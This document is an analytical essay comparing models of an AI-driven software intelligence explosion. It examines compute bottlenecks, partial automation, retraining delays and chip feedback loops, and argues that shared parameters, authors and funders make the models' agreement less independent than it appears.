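The AI Futures Model has the most distinctive mechanism. After coding is automated in this model, better software mainly makes the AI researchers better, whereas in the standard account it lets a company run more of them. Extra coding ability adds less and less because the company has limited computing power for experiments. Progress then depends on research taste, which determines how much the company learns from each experiment.

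To judge whether a software explosion will happen, Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen. The AI Futures Project considers research taste more useful, because it expects improvements in taste to drive any such explosion. Those improvements alone can keep shortening the doubling times if they are fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding good experiments.

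That condition closely resembles λ > β. Suppose, as a simplification, that the number of experiments is fixed and the value of each is proportional to A^m. Research effort is then proportional to A^m as well, and

growth rate of A = c · A^(λm−β)

Progress accelerates when λm is greater than β. If m is 1, this is the standard condition.

The mechanism still differs enough to matter. Modellers cannot infer m from counts of researchers and records of training efficiency, so they have to estimate it separately, and the AI Futures Project describes many of its parameter values as intuitive guesses. The results also differ. When only taste improves, doublings get slower in the project's median case but faster in Chan and colleagues' example.

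Trammell lists better taste as a separate way for automation to speed up research that does not require more researchers working in parallel. His ceiling would therefore be less of a problem for the AI Futures Model than for the others. Ord's point about generation time still applies, because a well-chosen experiment also takes time to run. If the AI Futures Model and a standard model both gave a short interval, their agreement would be some evidence that the result does not depend on the number of AI researchers. It would not show that the rule about ideas getting harder to find holds at such speeds.

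Kokotajlo calls the AI Futures Model the best existing model of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts it less for takeoff speeds than for timelines because few people have studied what happens after automation.

### Whether the assumptions decide the result

In an online discussion of AI 2027, one critic argued that "the assumptions overdetermine the conclusion", so forecasters should stop refining parameter ranges and test their basic assumptions, such as whether software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

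One of the forecasters replied that their model does not assume a software explosion. A substantial share of its simulations have no explosion, and in the slowest tenth of them, superintelligence does not arrive before 2100. A sceptic could enter different parameter values and get a probability of an explosion below 50%. The forecaster sympathised with people who reject a whole framework and not just its parameters, and felt much the same about *GATE*.

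The reply is right about whether an explosion happens, since in the standard equation, too, that depends on λ and β, which modellers take from data or their own judgement. The critic has a stronger case about what an explosion would look like. If a model uses a continuous power law with constant exponents and no ceiling on parallel work, every accelerating simulation goes to infinity, and no choice of parameter values produces the alternatives that Ord and Trammell describe.

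### The case for the shared equation

Modellers have good reasons to start from this equation. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones notes, while the number of researchers has multiplied. If progress were proportional to research effort, growth should have sped up. Jones's equation explains why it did not, and the evidence from Bloom and colleagues fits it well. The equation also makes an explosion harder to produce than earlier growth models did, because it accounts for ideas becoming harder to find.

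The equation also does not guarantee a fast takeoff. If r is 0.83, the value from computer chess, and λ is 1, progress slows after automation. Cunningham and colleagues start from the same theory and find that current feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of advanced AI, conclude that automating research might not transform economic growth unless AI also automates production.

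The equation is also least reliable for the later doublings of software efficiency, which take the least time. In Chan and colleagues' example, the first four doublings take about 12.5 of the 17 months and make software only 16 times as efficient as at the start. The remaining five, which extend the equation furthest beyond past experience, take less than five months. If they took twice as long, the total would still be under two years. The estimate would be far off only if progress slowed much more than that or stalled before superintelligence.

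The shared equation alone therefore cannot explain why so many modellers predict a short interval, because their predictions also depend on the values they put into it.

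## Assumptions about compute, full automation and retraining

Many modellers also simplify the research process. They assume that the number of AI systems doing research can grow without more chips for experiments, start their models when AI can already do all the research, and apply each improvement immediately, without time for retraining. All three simplifications make takeoff look faster, so errors in them would add up instead of cancelling out.

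### Research on a fixed stock of chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. A software explosion would multiply the number of researchers but leave the stock of chips unchanged. Whether progress could keep accelerating depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing without more chips.

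Whitfill and Wu build this into the growth equation. They make research effort E depend on both research computing power K and labour L:

E = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes E = K^γ · L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, so L grows with software efficiency A while K stays fixed. In the notation of the growth equation, their conditions for an explosion are:

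| σ | Condition for an explosion | What r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1−γ)λ > β | 1/(1−γ) |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | No positive r is enough |

When σ is below 1, the chips set a ceiling on research effort, so progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

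Even in the middle case, progress accelerates only if r is high. For a company that minimises its costs, γ equals computing power's share of research spending. OpenAI's share was about two-thirds in the figures that Ho and Whitfill used, so r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate, but the central estimates for chess, computer vision and language models are all below 2. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, where r is 1.39, acceleration disappears once γ passes about 0.28. With γ at 0.5, the nine doublings take a little over nine years instead of 17 months.

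### Estimating σ from companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations records one company's headcount, wages, chip rental prices and research computing power in one year. When wages rise relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants to save money will use more computing power per employee. σ measures how strongly it does so. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in relative wages goes with 2% more computing power per employee.

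Their baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which means labour and computing power are easy to substitute for each other. In a second version, they used the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models as the input to research, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as models grow. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

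The two versions give opposite answers because the price of computing power and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest training runs grew faster than its price fell, so an experiment near that size became more expensive relative to a researcher. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing power. They were probably using it in place of researchers if the price that matters is that of computing power, since buyers were shifting toward something that had become cheaper. If the price of a large experiment matters instead, companies spent a larger share despite the rising price, probably because they couldn't do without these experiments.

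Random error does not explain the gap. With the wider of the paper's two error estimates, the 95% interval for the baseline is about 1.3 to 3.9, which is entirely above 1, while the interval for the other version is entirely below 1, with an upper end of about 0.7.

Whitfill and Wu see a problem with each version. If the baseline were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. The experiment version relies more heavily on their weakest data, the figures for research compute. These all rest on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, a ratio they applied to every company in every year. The number of large experiments a company could run is therefore constant by assumption, and once they control for training compute, only headcount is left to vary with prices. The experiment version's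 estimate mostly reflects how companies' hiring moved with wages and chip prices, which is weak evidence about what researchers could do with a fixed number of experiments.

### Davidson's reply

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson argues that computing power probably would not stop a software explosion until its late stages. He is responding to Epoch AI. A study of American manufacturing had estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at about 0.7, and Epoch AI suggested that a similar value in AI research would end an explosion before software became even ten times as efficient.

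Davidson asks how much faster software progress could become if a company had unlimited AI researchers but no new chips. If labour and computing power have equal weight and ρ is negative, the maximum speed-up is 2^(1/|ρ|). The table also shows the speed-up from a thousand times as much labour under the same model. Neither column accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
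|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times. Davidson finds a limit below 10 implausible and has some doubts about anything below 30, because unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop them as soon as the result was clear and optimise every piece of code. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This range rests on his judgement about which speeds are believable, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit instead.

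He also gives reasons to distrust the economists' figures. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have most of. Fast-thinking AIs might do this in days or weeks. The figures also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best.

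His most important point is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of experiments that the same chips can run, both inputs grow together, and the condition for an explosion returns to λ > β whatever σ is. A smaller effect could be enough. With σ at 1, two-thirds of the weight on computing power and Chan and colleagues' exponents, progress accelerates if the compute needed per experiment falls more than about 58% as fast as the compute needed per unit of AI labour.

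A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better software does not let a company run more of those. Davidson answers that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow. This is evidence against a σ near zero, but it would be weaker evidence if companies began the decade with more computing power than their few researchers could use.

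Davidson's final estimate is a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson made a cruder adjustment in their report for Forethought, cutting their range for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2. Halving r has the same effect as setting σ to 1 and γ to 0.5.

Other modellers make similar choices. Davidson says that Forethought's software explosion report set ρ to 0. In a research note for METR, Kwa also uses 0 and reports that the AI Futures Model's median is −0.15. These values are at or above the top of the range that economists have measured elsewhere. The modellers may be right that AI research is different, but their agreement rests on similar arguments, and the only estimates from AI companies conflict.

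Of the three assumptions, the one about compute can change the result most, because a plausible change in it moves the result across the threshold for acceleration. Compute could also limit how much research speeds up when AI takes it over. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for that speedup is a factor of 8, which would be impossible with ρ at −0.4 and equal weights. If research did speed up that much and γ were 0.5, the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' example would take about 14 months instead of nine years.

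### Automating part of the research

Forethought's software explosion papers and Chan and colleagues' calculation start from AI that can do all AI research. Davidson's 2023 model included partial automation, but Forethought later left it out to study the software loop in more detail. Tadepalli brings it back because the standard equation lets the number of researchers make up for their quality. Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as the equation implies, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

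He divides AI research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α and people must do the rest. *Capability* gains raise α, and *efficiency* gains let a chip do more work on tasks AI can already do. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of finished code cannot make up for a lack of good research ideas. His σ describes substitution between tasks, and its central value is 0.61.

If AI labour were unlimited, human researchers would still hold research output to at most

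L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers. At his central σ, automating half the tasks allows about 6 times the output of the human staff alone, and automating 90% allows about 370 times. Efficiency gains alone run into this limit. Capability gains alone fail because they only spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

The slower kind of progress therefore determines the outcome. At Tadepalli's central values, each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the 2 needed, and multiplies the limit set by human labour by about 11.

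Efficiency is the slower of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown very quickly, and the exponent in the formula magnifies each reduction in the share left to people. If σ were 0, so that no task could replace another, his central estimate of capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35, still above the 1.07 for efficiency. The ranking is also more reliable than either number, because he divides both rates of progress by the same growth in research staff, and an error in that growth estimate could not change which is lower.

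The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of his uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. Growth in research staff is second, at 11%, and none of the other four inputs accounts for more than 2% on its own.

Dropping the assumption of full automation changes his result only a little. With full automation, an explosion would depend only on efficiency, and efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of his simulations. Without it, capability must also keep up, which lowers the share of simulations with an explosion to 49%.

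That comparison covers only whether progress would eventually accelerate. While people still do a large part of the work, progress could be much slower than in a model that begins with full automation. Tadepalli also leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, which could prevent an explosion that his model allows. He counts skill at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency, so his model could miss an explosion caused by AI that is far better than people at choosing them.

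### Automation that never reaches 100%

Kwa's timelines model for METR also leaves some work to people at every level of capability. He assumes that no task can replace another and that people, not AI, are always the constraint. People concentrate on whatever AI cannot do, so if AI does a fraction f of the work, effective labour is multiplied by 1/(1−f). Automating 90% multiplies it by 10, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, the automation curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI fully automates coding at a finite level of capability.

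Kwa still finds that research output would be 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035 in most simulations. Much of that increase comes from more chips. He gives labour only 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and computing power. With values from the middle of his ranges, going from no automation to 99% would make software progress only about 2.6 times as fast if the number of chips stayed the same. With a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips, progress does not keep accelerating under any combination of values in his ranges.

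Tadepalli also never lets automation reach 100%, yet about half of his simulations end in an explosion, so incomplete automation alone cannot explain Kwa's result. Much of the difference comes from the weight on computing power for experiments, which is high in Kwa's equation and absent from Tadepalli's. If labour had all the weight in Kwa's equation, some of his combinations would accelerate too.

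### Automation across the economy

Partial automation looks more powerful when a model includes the rest of the economy. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises their model of linked research sectors. In this model, AI does some of the tasks in every sector, and companies spend part of the extra output on chips that run more AI workers.

In this model, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, the economy's steady growth rate doubles. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished more slowly in chip research than in other research.

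The 13% threshold depends on a Cobb-Douglas assumption about tasks, which prevents the work left to people from becoming a bottleneck. The threshold is therefore no evidence that this work wouldn't limit growth. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would contribute less and growth would fade, though explosive growth could still happen if AI kept taking over new tasks fast enough.

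An economy just past the threshold could still take many decades to reach infinite output. In one simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks and doesn't estimate the time to superintelligence. Its inputs also overlap with those of the software models, because its calibration uses Bloom and colleagues' work and Epoch AI's 2024 study of language models.

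### Time to retrain

Retraining is one part of what Ord calls generation time, the delay before an improvement can speed up further research. Training a leading model takes about three months.

Eth and Davidson considered the problem in their 2025 report for Forethought. A company can use some of its efficiency gains to train faster instead of training a more powerful model. With a thirtyfold gain, for example, it could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for capability. Suppose the first training run after automation takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before. Any number of runs would then fit into 20 months. If each run took 75% as long as the one before, they would fit into eight months.

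Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. An explosion would still require progress to keep accelerating after the company has used part of every gain to speed up retraining, and they accept that this may be impossible.

Davidson estimated the delay from retraining in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Without retraining, he expects software efficiency to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining requires a sixth doubling to halve the training time, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger when progress accelerates faster. With Chan and colleagues' exponents, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings without retraining and 3.6 with it, which extends their 17 months to about 23.

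He also built a toy model in which the delay is much longer. It starts just after AI has automated research, when software efficiency is doubling roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as when he wrote. Half of the computing power goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table shows how long software efficiency takes to become infinite.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
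|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two analyses differ because they start from different conditions. In the 20% estimate, companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over all the research. In the toy model, full automation arrives suddenly, when a training run still takes one to three months. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless companies have already cut training runs to a month or less, or can make large gains without retraining. Such gains could come from running models more efficiently or from better tools around them.

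Retraining therefore makes takeoff 1.2 to 3 times as long, but it does not change whether progress accelerates in these models. It matters most for forecasts of takeoff within a few months.

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 revision added this delay by simulating the training run of the leading AI model, and takeoff became somewhat slower. The earlier version, released nine months after Forethought published its analysis of the same problem, had left the delay out. That omission is one reason Halstead set a minimum length for some of his simulated takeoffs.

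Training data could be another such constraint. AI might need millions of recorded examples of how people do each job, which could take years to collect. Forethought investigated this and doubted that it would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

### Automating chip design and production

Holding hardware fixed has the opposite effect, because it leaves out two feedback loops that would speed up takeoff, one in chip design and one in chip production by AI and robots. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration, if people did nothing to slow it down, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production. Because the loops reinforce one another, the chance rises to 75% for software and chip design together, and to 90% for all three.

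The figure for chip design starts from a historical r of about 5 for hardware research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill attribute 60% of that research to human thinking, which gives 3. They double this because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, then reduce the result to about 4 because returns are falling. An r of 4 is far above 1 and would outweigh a modest shortfall in software. But the adjustments are rough judgements, and the loops could fail together, because all three would be weaker if extra intelligence added little to research.

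These loops would probably shorten a slow takeoff more than a fast one, since new chips take years to design and manufacture. Even without them, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold during an 18-month takeoff. In Davidson's formula, the maximum speed of research rises in proportion to the number of chips, so a limit of 6 times the original speed would rise to about 36 times. In a three-month takeoff, it would rise only to about 8 times. A shortage of computing power is therefore a stronger objection to a takeoff lasting a few months than to one lasting several years.

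## Borrowed parameters, overlapping authors and shared funders

Takeoff models depend on many quantities that nobody has measured, so modellers estimate them using judgement. They also read one another's papers, ask the same colleagues for advice and sometimes have the same funder. Any of these links could put one person's mistake into several models.

### Parameters set by judgement

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. The AI Futures Project took only some of their values from data and calls the rest intuitive guesses. One of these guesses is whether each doubling of the time horizon needs less progress than the one before. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing it could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

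The AI 2027 takeoff forecast used a value of r, as Forethought's papers do. The forecast's value looks like a measurement, but it came from the team's judgement and not from the history of AI research. They guessed how long human researchers alone would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, then worked out which r would fit that guess. An error in Epoch AI's measurements of software progress would therefore not have affected their r, but an error in their guess would have affected both that stage of the takeoff and the acceleration after it.

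Forethought used other people's guesses for one of its parameters, the distance between fully automated research and the ultimate limits of software. One of its modellers said in an online discussion that Forethought had interviewed people about possible gains beyond the efficiency of the human brain, asked how large those gains might be, and had others review the results. One reviewer suggested that further fundamental improvements were possible, and the modeller included them to avoid making the estimate too cautious. The modeller also agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations. A wider range would make the most dramatic explosions more probable, but it would have less effect on Forethought's 60% chance of fitting three years of progress into one, because a large initial jump in research speed is enough for that.

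Kwa's own model has only eight parameters, which makes it easier to check, but he had no better data for them. He describes the assumptions behind them as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around". For example, he assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research work in January 2026. He chose his projection of computing power after 2030 to approximate the one in the AI Futures Model. He built the model and wrote it up in about 15 hours.

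Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. That is fair for the parts he removed or changed, including research taste, time horizons and full automation, but his model cannot check the parts he kept. If computing power grows more slowly in the 2030s than the AI Futures Project expects, both models will be wrong in the same direction. Kwa set by judgement the two parameters that can delay automation most in his model, β and the rate at which better software leads to more automation.

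Kwa also lists data that could replace some of the guesses. Randomised trials, transcripts of coding sessions and interviews with company staff could show how much of the work AI does now. Repeated trials, or tests in which older models attempt the jobs that people now give to newer ones, could show how fast that share is growing. He would also like to test the whole model on past data, but doubts this is feasible because AI automated very little research before 2025.

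### Borrowing a value or a whole model

Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, from *GATE*, but this does little harm. Other models of AI-driven growth, including Davidson's from 2023, use values between 0.5 and 0.67. All these values are based on economists' estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, so their agreement is weak evidence about AI research.

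However, an error in σ would hardly change Tadepalli's result. With his other inputs at their central values, efficiency remains the limiting factor for every σ in his range of 0 to 0.83.

Tadepalli also borrows Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's estimate that 46% of time-horizon growth comes from better algorithms instead of more computing power. If the true share were 31%, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, his capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 2.3, still well above his efficiency returns.

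The growth rate of research staff is more important. Tadepalli uses 0.86 a year, which lies between two published values: 0.85 from Ho and Whitfill, and 0.88 from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who used Epoch AI's data. Across his range for this input, the efficiency returns run from 0.80 to 1.44, so an error in the borrowed figure could change the predicted outcome from an explosion to a slowdown, or the reverse.

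Forecasters can also borrow a whole model, as one did in early 2025 by putting new inputs into Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The forecaster raised the assumed growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, based on newer data from Epoch AI, and assumed that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. These changes moved the projected date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. In the updated model, algorithms became at least a million times as efficient during the two years around full automation.

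The new date contained new information because the inputs had changed, but the extremely fast progress around full automation still came from Davidson's equations. Counting the update as a second model that predicts a fast takeoff would mean counting those equations twice.

### Three methods that agreed "independently"

In August 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive "gave basically the same answer, independently". His team had begun extrapolating METR's time horizons, the revenue of the leading AI company, and *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. He had guessed the parameters without working out in his head what dates they would give, and the agreement made him somewhat more confident in the result.

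The uplift method is the easiest to follow. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so

time until the Automated Coder = T · log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

where U₀ is uplift today, U₁ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and T is the time that uplift minus 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's median values were 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and five months for T. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives spring 2028, close to the mid-2028 date he had forecast earlier in the year.

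All three values depend partly on other people or on the team's existing model:

- For uplift today, Kokotajlo weighed several sources. A METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole.
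- For the doubling time, Anthropic's surveys suggested about three and a half months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Greenblatt and Lifland, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly.
- For the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, he started from the full AI Futures Model, which gives 32 in its median case, and lowered it because the model ignores AI's ability to complete coding tasks in less efficient ways than people do.

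With a doubling time of three and a half months, the answer would have been about 15 months instead of 21. Kokotajlo moved his date about half a year later by deferring to his colleagues. This may have made his forecast more accurate, but it made the forecast less independent of theirs.

The other two methods rely on judgement to a similar degree. Extrapolating revenue requires a guess about how much the leading company will be earning when the Automated Coder arrives. Extrapolating time horizons requires a guess about how long a task an Automated Coder must be able to complete. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. The table shows the effect of changing one judgement in each method.

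| Method | Value to judge | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | Uplift today, from 1.04 to 4 | Between 44 and 13 months from now, with Kokotajlo's other values |
| Revenue | The company's revenue when the Automated Coder arrives | A tenfold higher figure adds 14 to 17 months, if revenue grows five- to sevenfold a year |
| Time horizon | The horizon required, from one month to 100 years | A difference of about 41 months, if the horizon doubles every four months |

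Guesses that can vary this much would rarely produce three similar dates by chance. The three trends may point to the same period, or Kokotajlo may have unconsciously favored values that fit a date he already had in mind, since he has forecast AI for years and already expected the Automated Coder in 2028. He did no calculation beforehand, which is evidence against deliberate fitting but not against unconscious bias.

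His team raised the same worry in a footnote to the August update, saying that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. The one exception was Lifland, who had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift values.

All three methods also rely on the AI Futures Model. Each method sets the level of capability at which the Automated Coder arrives, and the model then calculates when AI will reach that level. It uses the same projections of computing power and research staff for all three, and the same account of how AI speeds up research. If computing power grows more slowly than the team projects, all three dates will be too early. Halstead, the third forecaster, described these projections as somewhat rough and noted that nobody had updated them since December.

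Kokotajlo then added a fourth comparison, based on the team's estimate that real progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. He called this an interesting convergence with the other methods. The calculation uses different evidence, but it stretches a schedule that Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote. If the original schedule put the Automated Coder too close to its other milestones, the stretched version does too.

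The three methods would be closer to independent if separate people chose the parameters for each, without knowing one another's answers or the team's existing forecast. These people could also fix the thresholds for revenue, uplift and time horizon before anyone ran a calculation, and each could make their own projection of computing power. Forecasters could then use each method to predict its own trend a year ahead and check whether the three tend to miss in the same direction.

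Even then, their agreement would only concern the start of takeoff, because none of the three trends measures what happens after AI has automated coding. The length of takeoff in the AI Futures Model depends much more on how quickly AI's research taste improves, and two of the three forecasters drew on the same forthcoming evaluation of this by a new organisation, P-Zero Research. Lifland raised his median for the rate of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing it, and it also influenced Halstead's value of 2.69. Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher than theirs.

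### Authors, reviewers and colleagues

A small group of people wrote much of the work on takeoff. Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model and co-wrote Forethought's reports on the software explosion. Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, including Davidson, his Forethought co-author Daniel Eth, and Anton Korinek. Parker Whitfill estimated r with Anson Ho and studied compute bottlenecks with Cheryl Wu. Whitfill and Wu then wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with Tom Cunningham, Phil Trammell, Basil Halperin and others. Halperin also worked with Davidson, Korinek and Thomas Houlden on the model of linked research sectors.

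Two models can share an error if one takes a number or an equation from the other. They might also share one less directly if the same person advises on both, but having a contributor in common does not by itself produce a shared error. The table lists these cases separately.

| From | To | What passed between them | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* | Method for estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs | Equation |
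| AI Futures Model | Kwa's model for METR | Basic structure, and computing power after 2030 | Equation and parameter |
| Halperin and Houlden | Davidson and colleagues, on whether progress will accelerate | The mathematics behind the argument | Equation |
| Ho and Whitfill | Chan and colleagues | λ and β | Parameters |
| Ho and others | Chan and colleagues | First doubling time of 4.5 months | Parameter |
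| *GATE* | Tadepalli | σ | Parameter |
| Ho and Whitfill; Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Tadepalli | Growth of research staff | Parameter |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Tadepalli | Share of time-horizon growth due to algorithms | Parameter |
| Greenblatt | Kokotajlo | Views on coding uplift and its doubling time | Judgement behind a parameter |
| Davidson, Eth and Korinek | Chan and colleagues | Co-authorship | Shared authors |
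| Ho, Cunningham, Wu and Greenblatt | Chan and colleagues | Comments and conversations | Acquaintance |
| Davidson, Trammell, Wu, Chan and Cunningham | Tadepalli | Comments | Acquaintance |
| Kokotajlo | Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Wrote part of the post that introduced it | Acquaintance |
| Epoch AI | Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Built its interactive website | Acquaintance |

Anson Ho's work has the most direct effect on a headline figure. The estimate that progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half depends on only three numbers, λ, β and the time of the first doubling, all of which come from papers Ho co-wrote. Chan and colleagues also thank him for his comments. Chan's co-authors include prominent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Their support for the paper's argument is worth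 knowing about, but it adds no new measurements to the calculation.

The same paper cites the model of linked research sectors as indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. Davidson and Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the citation does not show two separate groups reaching the same conclusion, though the argument may still be sound.

Two groups have used Greenblatt's judgements. He advised Kokotajlo on uplift, and he supplied the estimate that Davidson and Houlden use to describe what a millionfold increase in effective compute would mean for AI researchers. Neither contribution determines how long a takeoff lasts, because his views on uplift help set a start date and his other estimate helps interpret Forethought's results after they are calculated.

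The effect of ordinary feedback is harder to judge. A good reviewer makes a model more reliable by removing mistakes, but a reviewer who comments on many papers can also spread an assumption among them. The reviewer who persuaded Forethought to allow for further improvements in software directly influenced a parameter, and readers could not tell this from a name in the acknowledgements alone.

In another case, contact between modellers led to disagreement, so not every conversation is evidence of copying. Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model does not use a Cobb-Douglas equation for labour and computing power. Lifland replied that with such an equation, unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed amount of labour, which he found implausible. Kwa found this less implausible and used Cobb-Douglas in his own model.

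### Where the money comes from

Davidson wrote the Full Takeoff Model, an early takeoff model, as an employee of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy has also funded Epoch AI, which supplied many of the measurements behind r, including some of the most widely used. It has also funded GovAI, where Chan and Tadepalli work, and they later used Epoch's data. This shared funding could make the models' errors more alike in several ways, and the evidence for each is different.

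The funder's influence is clearest in the choice of questions. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Davidson's report, also from Open Philanthropy, kept that framework and added the effects of automation. *GATE* later used the same method to estimate computing requirements. The funder's interest in the speed of takeoff therefore helped create a way of modelling it that other groups adopted.

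Funders' choice of questions can affect what everyone leaves out. It does not determine the answers, since Cotra's report gave a median date of 2050. But if funders pay for work on how strongly AI speeds up research, and hardly anyone pays for experiments on how many AI agents can usefully work in parallel, every modeler will have to guess about the second topic. Trammell has pointed out that this gap exists. It is not known whether funders' priorities caused it, and the difficulty of running such experiments before capable agents existed is at least as good an explanation.

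Funders may prefer to hire and support people who already think a fast takeoff is plausible, and such people are also more likely to apply. The modellers mostly expected advanced AI milestones much sooner than the wider field did. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

That difference is consistent with selection, but it could also have other causes. The AI Futures Project believes that most of the academics had not thought much about the question, and their answers changed greatly with the wording. AI has also progressed faster than many people expected in 2023. Even the forecast from Davidson's model moved from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on computing power and algorithms. The survey also concerns when advanced AI will arrive, so it is at best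 indirect evidence about how selection might affect estimates of the takeoff interval.

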